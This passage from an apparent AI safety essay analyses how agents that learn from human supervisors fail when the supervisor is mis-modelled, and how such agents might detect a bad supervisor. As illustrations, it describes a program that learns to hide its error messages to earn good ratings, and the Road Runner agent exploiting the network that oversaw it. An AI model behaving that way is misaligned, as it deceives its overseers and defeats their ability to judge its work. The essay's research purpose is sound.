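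Local generalization fails too. The situations with and without a pedestrian look identical to the robot, so the distance between them is zero. Local generalization then implies that the driver's action in one is exactly as safe in the other, which is false. The Golden Handcuffs agent has a similar problem. Its mentors have often driven past the van, so driving past it is no longer unprecedented.

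The designers could give the robot a better camera, or have the driver demonstrate while seeing only the robot's camera picture. With only that picture, she would have to slow down at every parked van, and the robot could safely copy that. The demonstrations would be slower, but they would also show whether she can drive safely with so little information. The robot could instead ask her at every parked van, but the designers would have to add that rule, because nothing in the imitator's models would make it ask.

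### A wrong model of the supervisor

Some agents infer what a supervisor values from her choices. This requires a model of how she chooses, and a small error in the model can lead to a large error about her values. Under soft maximisation, if she takes action a r times as often as action b, the difference in value between them is

Q(a) − Q(b) = ln(r)/β.

Suppose a driver uses a main road ten times as often as a shortcut past a school, only because the main road is safer. If β is actually 1, the main road is better by ln(10), or 2.3 units. The designers value the time saved by the shortcut at 1 unit, so the robot should stay on the main road. But if they assume β is 5, they infer a difference of only 0.46 units, and the robot takes the shortcut. They overestimated the driver's reliability, so they treated her occasional use of the shortcut as evidence that she hardly minded it. Underestimating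 β would have made the robot too cautious.

The model can predict behaviour almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about values. Suppose that accidental slips make the supervisor take every action at least once in a thousand choices, and that the designers' model leaves slips out. The designers will then infer that no action loses more than about ln(1,000)/β, or 6.9/β. If they assume that β is 100, a trap that destroys all value will appear to lose at most 7 per cent of it. The model can produce this error even if it predicts each of the supervisor's choice probabilities to within about a thousandth.

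*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is especially vulnerable because its theorem requires the advisor to be so reliable. For a horizon of a million rounds, β has to be roughly 10,000. If an action has a one in ten chance of losing everything, an agent that assumes this β expects the advisor to take it with probability at most e^(−1,000). If she takes it once by accident and nothing happens, the agent has overwhelming evidence for any hypothesis in which the action is harmless.

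Designers can also be wrong about which options the supervisor had. Suppose a surgeon refers difficult patients to a specialist and operates quickly on the rest. If the designers do not know about the referrals, they will conclude from her operations that working quickly is best for every patient. A robot that learns this may operate quickly on patients she would have referred. The opposite error is usually less dangerous. If the designers think she could have used an instrument that her theatre does not have, they will conclude that she dislikes it, and the robot will avoid it unnecessarily.

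Feedback has a similar weakness when the supervisor misunderstands what the agent did. Suppose a person rates two runs of a program, one without errors and one that hid its error messages. Both look clean, so she gives them the same rating. Designers who assume she saw everything will infer that she doesn't mind errors. If hiding errors is faster than avoiding them, the program will learn to hide them. To correct for this, the designers would need a model of what she believed about each run, and that model could be wrong too.

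### Experiments with imperfect teachers

The travel agency and Mentee simulations do not test these violations, because their supervisors satisfied the premises. DexDICE, Seo and colleagues' method, comes closer because one of its two teachers may be slow and the other unsafe.

Suppose the safe driver usually takes a long detour, sometimes takes the main road, and never uses a level crossing with broken lights. The fast driver takes the main road on half of her trips and the crossing on the other half. The ideal learner imitates the fast driver but uses only routes the safe driver might take, so it always takes the main road. Penalising distance from the safe driver would instead push it towards the detour. Seo and colleagues assume that some policy uses only actions both demonstrators might take. If the safe driver had never taken the main road, no such policy would exist here.

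In theory, this constraint is as fragile as Kosoy's original check. As with the stop signs, the crossing would be in the safe driver's support if the driver used it just once in a billion trips, although the method's threshold would probably exclude such a rare choice in practice.

The threshold may also help to explain why DexDICE kept its costs low in the test that replaced some safe demonstrations with unsafe ones. The method scores each state-action pair by how common it is in the safe demonstrations compared with the unlabelled data. Suppose a dangerous turn makes up 30 per cent of the unlabelled data and 0.5 per cent of the supposedly safe data. Its ratio is about 0.017, compared with about 1.4 for everything else. Rejecting the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of the safe data, as in the experiments, would remove every example of the turn. If the turn made up 5 per cent of the safe data,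 at least four fifths of its examples would remain. A higher threshold would tolerate more contamination, but it would also exclude more safe but rare behaviour.

That test used a fixed set of demonstrations, so the learner could not find and exploit its teachers' mistakes during training, unlike the Road Runner agent, which exploited the mistakes of the network that oversaw it.

### Noticing a bad supervisor

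An agent that never sees how well its actions turn out cannot discover that its supervisor is bad. Plaut and colleagues assume that their agent observes only the mentor's actions, so it behaves the same way whether those actions are safe or disastrous. The imitator's models can differ in their predictions of what the demonstrator will do, but they do not evaluate her actions. If she is predictably reckless, the predictions soon converge and the imitator seldom asks for help.

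An agent that does observe harm can compare the supervisor's record with what it expected. Suppose a good supervisor causes harm in one query in 1,000 and a bad one in one query in 100, and the agent starts with even odds between them. If the supervisor is bad, the agent needs about 330 queries to become 99 per cent sure of it, and by then she has caused about three harms. Lower error rates do not reduce the number of harms. If the two rates are one in a billion and one in 100 million, the agent needs about 330 million queries, but she still causes about three harms in that time. Three harms may be acceptable in a restaurant booking service, but even one is too many if it is a trap.

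An agent could gather evidence with less harm by counting close calls, and Plaut and colleagues accept that it may be able to detect them in some cases. If there are 100 close calls for every harm, and a bad supervisor has ten times as many of both as a good one, the agent can reach the same confidence after about three close calls, with an expected 0.03 harms. But this works only for dangers that come with some warning.

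Disagreement between two supervisors can reveal a mistake before anyone acts on it. But a second person has to answer each query, and most disagreements will be harmless. Suppose two supervisors legitimately prefer different actions in a tenth of 6,000 queries, and each makes a dangerous mistake once in a billion answers. The agent would raise about 600 alarms, while the expected number of dangerous mistakes would be about 0.00001. Whoever had to judge every alarm would probably stop taking them seriously.

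An agent that notices a bad supervisor still needs a way to stop relying on her, and the Golden Handcuffs agent defined by Ebtekar and Cohen has none. Each mentor keeps a preset probability of being chosen for exploration, however badly she performs. With a large enough L, the safety rule takes control away from the optimiser immediately after a mentor causes a simple catastrophic event for the first time. A mentor could then shut the agent down, but it might be the same mentor who caused the event. Designers could give a doubtful mentor a smaller share of the exploration, but the agent would then learn from her more slowly if she turned out to be the best one. Cutting her share from one half to one hundredth makes the main term in the bound on the agent's shortfall 2,500 times as large.

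An agent in Kosoy's framework might be able to detect an advisor's lapse, because every hypothesis may rule it out. In the two-environment example, suppose the advisor takes b and enters the trap. Under one hypothesis she would never take b, and under the other b would not lead to a trap. When an observation rules out every hypothesis, the algorithm in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* resets them all to equal probability, a choice the essay calls arbitrary. Designers could instead make the agent stop and call for an investigation. In this example the agent would already be in the trap, but if a lapse caused damage gradually, stopping could prevent further damage.
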